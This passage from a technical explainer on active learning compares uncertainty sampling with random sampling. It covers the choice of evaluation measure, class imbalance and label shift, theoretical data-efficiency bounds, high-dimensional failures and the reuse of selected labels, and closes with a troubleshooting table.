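The MAGIC data come from a telescope that has to tell gamma rays, the signal, from background events. With 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling was better than random sampling by one measure and worse by five others:

| Measure | Uncertainty minus random, in points |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | +1.12 |
| Average precision | −2.21 |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | −3.20 |
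| True-positive rate at 2% false positives | −5.19 |
| True-positive rate at 5% false positives | −8.31 |
| True-positive rate at 10% false positives | −9.23 |

Average precision measures how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones. The last four rows give the share of gamma rays the model finds when the threshold is set to accept the stated share of background events. These rows matter most here because, according to the dataset's documentation, mistaking a background event for a gamma ray is worse than the reverse.

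Selection near the boundary can produce this pattern, though Uy didn't test the cause. Balanced accuracy depends only on which side of the 50% boundary each example falls on, and uncertainty sampling collects labels near that boundary. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate depends on a much stricter threshold, and the highest-scoring background events set that threshold. Uncertainty sampling mostly skips these confident mistakes, and they count for little in Liu and Li's equivalent loss. A logistic regression has one set of weights for all examples, so fitting the boundary region better can make the ranking worse elsewhere.

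Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 gamma rays and 1,000 background events. Model A gets 80% of each right at the 50% threshold, so 800 gamma rays and 200 background events lie above it. If A is as confident about these 200 mistakes as about the 800 correct answers, raising the threshold until only 100 background events remain also removes half of the gamma rays, leaving a true-positive rate of 40%. Model B gets only 78% of each right, but the 220 background events it mistakes for gamma rays lie just above the threshold. Raising the threshold until 100 of them remain removes perhaps 150 gamma rays, which leaves a true-positive rate of 63%. A's balanced accuracy is two points higher than B's, but its true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate, the measure that matters, is 23 points lower.

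The tuning may have added to the problem, because it chose the regularisation by balanced accuracy, which for uncertainty sampling was measured mostly on examples near the decision boundary.

Selection can also look better under a measure that emphasises large errors. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) trained models to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The gains over random selection were larger in root-mean-square error, which weights large errors more heavily, than in mean absolute error. The paper attributes this to active learning mainly reducing the worst errors. Researchers should therefore choose a measure that suits how the model will be used, before seeing any results.

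### Rare classes and changed class shares

*Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* separated two problems that often occur together in factories. The first is class imbalance, because defects are rare. The second is label shift, meaning that the class shares differ between the pool and the data in use. Stored images contain a larger share of defects than the production line does, because factories have limited storage and keep mainly suspicious images.

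The study cut photographs of potato leaves and steel plates into smaller images and built pools of 4,300 images, of which between 5% and 100% had a defect. The models marked the defective pixels. Each run labelled 2% of the pool per round until 20% was labelled, and the study repeated each run 15 times. The score was F1 on the defective pixels.

The gains over random sampling came mostly when one class was rare in the pool. On the potato images, entropy sampling beat random sampling by 0.344 in F1 when 5% of the images had a defect, but by only 0.008 when all of them did. In the 5% case, entropy sampling found about three-quarters of the defective images by labelling a fifth of the pool, whereas random sampling would be expected to find a fifth of them.

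Label shift, by contrast, lowered the score of every method. The table shows the percentage of F1 that the models lost when only 5% of the test images had a defect, compared with a test set that matched the pool:

| Share of defective images in the pool | Entropy, potato | Random, potato | Random, steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.7% | 8.4% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 20.2% | 19.5% | 35.1% |
| 75% | 34.1% | 35.1% | 54.6% |
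| 95% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 72.0% |
| 100% | 51.6% | 50.2% | 79.8% |

A shift in the other direction, towards more defects in use, barely reduced F1. Much of this asymmetry may come from the F1 score itself. A detector that finds 80% of defects and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy cases has an F1 of 0.84 when half the cases are defective. When 5% are defective, its F1 is 0.43, because false alarms outnumber correct ones. A model can therefore lose about half its F1 without getting any worse at recognising defects. F1 fell as much with random sampling as with entropy sampling, so a drop in F1 after deployment is not evidence that the selection went wrong.

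Galaxy sampling, a method designed for unbalanced data, was worse than random sampling in half of the configurations. It helped only when defects were very rare.

### Why easy problems gain more

The gain also depends on how accurate the model can become. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) defines data efficiency as the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given error, divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs. A value of 3 means uncertainty sampling needs a third as many labels.

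They ran logistic regression on 21 datasets with a random seed set of 100 labels and a total budget of 1,000. Efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the model's error when trained on all the data. When that error was below 10%, efficiency was at least 3. They had left out two datasets on which active learning beat training on all the data, and two others with unusual learning curves.

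The reason is that logistic regression learns little from examples it already predicts confidently. If p is the predicted probability, an example adds information about the parameters in proportion to p(1 − p). This is ¼ at the boundary but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. In the simplest case, the efficiency is therefore

¼ / (average of p(1 − p) over the population)

For a calibrated model, the chance of a wrong prediction is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and p(1 − p) always lies between half of that and all of it. Averaging over the population gives

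1/(4 · error) < efficiency < 1/(2 · error)

| Lowest error the model can reach | Predicted efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 to 25 |
| 5% | 5 to 10 |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 |
| 25% | 1 to 2 |

Mussmann and Liang prove this for a two-stage version of uncertainty sampling, as the number of labels grows without limit. The proof assumes that an example's distance from the boundary is independent of its other features and that the model is right near the boundary. The second assumption excludes cases where selection leads to a worse solution, such as the missed clusters in Dasgupta and Hsu's example.

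In a simulation with two bell-shaped clusters, the efficiency never reached 1.1 when the clusters overlapped so much that the best boundary misclassified 21% of the points. It exceeded 5 when they were far enough apart for an error of about 1%. Anyone with similar labelled data can train on all of it and use the error to forecast the efficiency before starting.

### More features than labels

These results come from datasets with fewer than 100 features and 1,000 labels. In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) proved that when there are far more features than labels, uncertainty sampling can do worse than random sampling even if every label is correct.

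The usual explanation for failures with few labels is a cold start, meaning the model isn't good enough to "know what it doesn't know" (*Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, 2024). Țifrea and colleagues ruled this out by selecting the examples nearest to the true boundary, which no real project could do. The results were even worse than with the model's own estimate of the boundary.

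In a mathematical example, one feature determines the label and all the others are noise. With few labels and many features, many classifiers can separate the training examples, and logistic regression converges to the one with the widest margin. That classifier is roughly a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Its weight on the useful feature is about the average distance of the examples from the true boundary. Its combined weight on the d noise features is about √(d/n), where n is the number of labels, no matter how the program chose the examples.

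Suppose there are 10,000 features and 100 labels, and the one useful feature has a standard deviation of 3 while the rest are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The combined weight on the noise features is about 10. Randomly chosen examples lie 2.4 from the boundary on average, so the noise has about four times the weight of the useful feature, and the classifier gets about 30% of new examples wrong. The 100 examples nearest the boundary in a pool of 800 lie only 0.24 from it on average, so the noise has about 42 times the weight. The error is then about 48%, barely better than guessing, because the selected examples hardly differ in the one feature that matters.

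Țifrea and colleagues then tested logistic regression on 15 real datasets with more than 100 features, starting from six labels. They removed the examples that a linear model couldn't classify, which should have favoured uncertainty sampling. On most datasets, random sampling was still more likely to do better over a wide range of budgets up to a quarter of the number of features. On nine of the 15, the typical largest loss from uncertainty sampling exceeded the typical largest gain. With more labels, uncertainty sampling usually overtook random sampling.

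A larger random seed set reduced the damage. Removing the quarter or half of the pool closest to the boundary of a model trained on all the labels also helped, but this isn't possible in practice because those labels aren't available. Skipping the examples closest to the current model's boundary didn't help. Even with some uniform selection mixed in, uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling at many budgets.

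Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, worked out how much of the labeling budget should go to the random seed set when the numbers of examples and features are comparable. The program trains a linear model on the seed set, spends the rest of the budget on the examples nearest to that model's boundary, and trains again on everything. With a fixed total budget, the error is U-shaped in the size of the seed set, because a small seed set gives a poor first boundary and a large one leaves few labels for selected examples. The error had the same U-shape for logistic regression trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

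In the setting tested, most ways of splitting the label budget between the seed set and the selected points beat random sampling. The main exception was a seed set with about as many labels as features. In that case the first model overfits badly and selects a biased sample, which raises the final error even though the total number of labels is the same.

Neural networks can behave differently from linear models. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (2024) proves that, for a particular kind of data, a network trained with uncertainty sampling reaches negligible test error, while one trained on random samples has a test error that stays above a fixed level, even though both fit their training data. However, Țifrea and colleagues also saw poor results from uncertainty sampling with deep networks on several image tasks, and they left open whether the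 cause was the same as in linear models.

### Reusing the labels for another model

Labelled data usually outlast the model that selected them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested what happens when a different model trains on them. They used three kinds of text classifier: a support vector machine (SVM) and two neural networks, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which reads text word by word. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy, in percent, after training on 20% of each pool, with entropy sampling or its SVM equivalent:

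| Who chose the texts | Movie reviews | Subjectivity | Question types | Customer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 67.2 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 68.0 |
| The LSTM itself | 67.0 | 87.6 | 73.3 | 66.3 |
| The CNN | 65.8 | 85.8 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| The SVM | 65.1 | 86.3 | 72.7 | 66.6 |

The LSTM's own selection beat random sampling on two of the four datasets, while selections by other models beat random sampling in only one case out of eight. Across all the tabulated text classification results, active learning beat random sampling 60.9% of the time when the same model selected the data and trained on it, and 37.5% of the time when the models differed. Active learning worked better for finding names of people and places in text, where the gains were consistent even when the models differed.

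These models are obsolete, and later tests on pretrained language models were more encouraging. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, 2023) tested 72 combinations of dataset, selection method and pair of models, using BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Training on examples selected by another model was significantly better than training on a random sample in 40 combinations, significantly worse in 17 and about equal in 15. When they ignored the first 500 labels, only five of the 72 were worse.

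Entropy sampling was the riskiest method early on, doing worse than random in 11 of its 24 combinations. BADGE, which also selects for variety, did worse in two. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that data transfer well when both models would have selected similar examples in a similar order. Bigger differences in this order did go with smaller gains, but the correlations were weak, between −0.11 and −0.38. They attribute BADGE's advantage to its sampling along the whole boundary in each round, whereas entropy sampling picks clumps of similar examples whose location depends on the model.

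Changing to a larger model of the same family after selecting the data may be safer. In *Boosting Active Learning with Knowledge Transfer* (2025), a 50-layer image network did best when trained on the images that the paper's own method selected with an 18-layer version.

A team that expects to change models can choose a higher T, which ties the data less closely to the first model, and keep some labeled examples that were chosen at random. It can then compare the old and new models on the same random test set, and check whether the new model learns more from the examples chosen by uncertainty sampling than from an equal number of random ones.

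### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning is worse than random only in the first rounds | Unreliable scores, or fewer labels than features | A larger random seed set, then a higher T |
| It stays worse, and there are far more features than labels | Examples near the boundary say little about the useful features | Random labels, or a smaller set of features |
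| Its advantage shrinks as labels accumulate | Random sampling is catching up, which is normal | Stopping when the gain no longer pays for the extra work |
| It gains almost nothing at any budget | The task has a high unavoidable error, or hard cases are common in the pool | Checking the error on similar data that already have labels |
| Accuracy rises while average precision or the true-positive rate falls | Selection concentrates on the 50% threshold | Measuring at the threshold people will use, and adding a uniform share |
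| Annotators often disagree about the selected examples | Hard cases are collecting wrong labels | A second label for each selected example, or a higher T |
| The selected batch is full of odd examples | Outliers or noise at the top of the ranking | Reading the batch and skipping the most uncertain examples |
| The model does well on its own labels but fails on one type of test example | The loop missed a cluster | A uniform share, or sampling by cluster |
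| Scores fall in use, for active and random training alike | The class shares changed | A test set with the new class shares, and a new decision threshold |
| A new model does worse on the old labels than on random ones | The selection suited the old model | More random labels before restarting the loop |
| The winner changes with the seed or the software | Too few paired runs, or different implementations | At least six pairs, with both methods in the same code |
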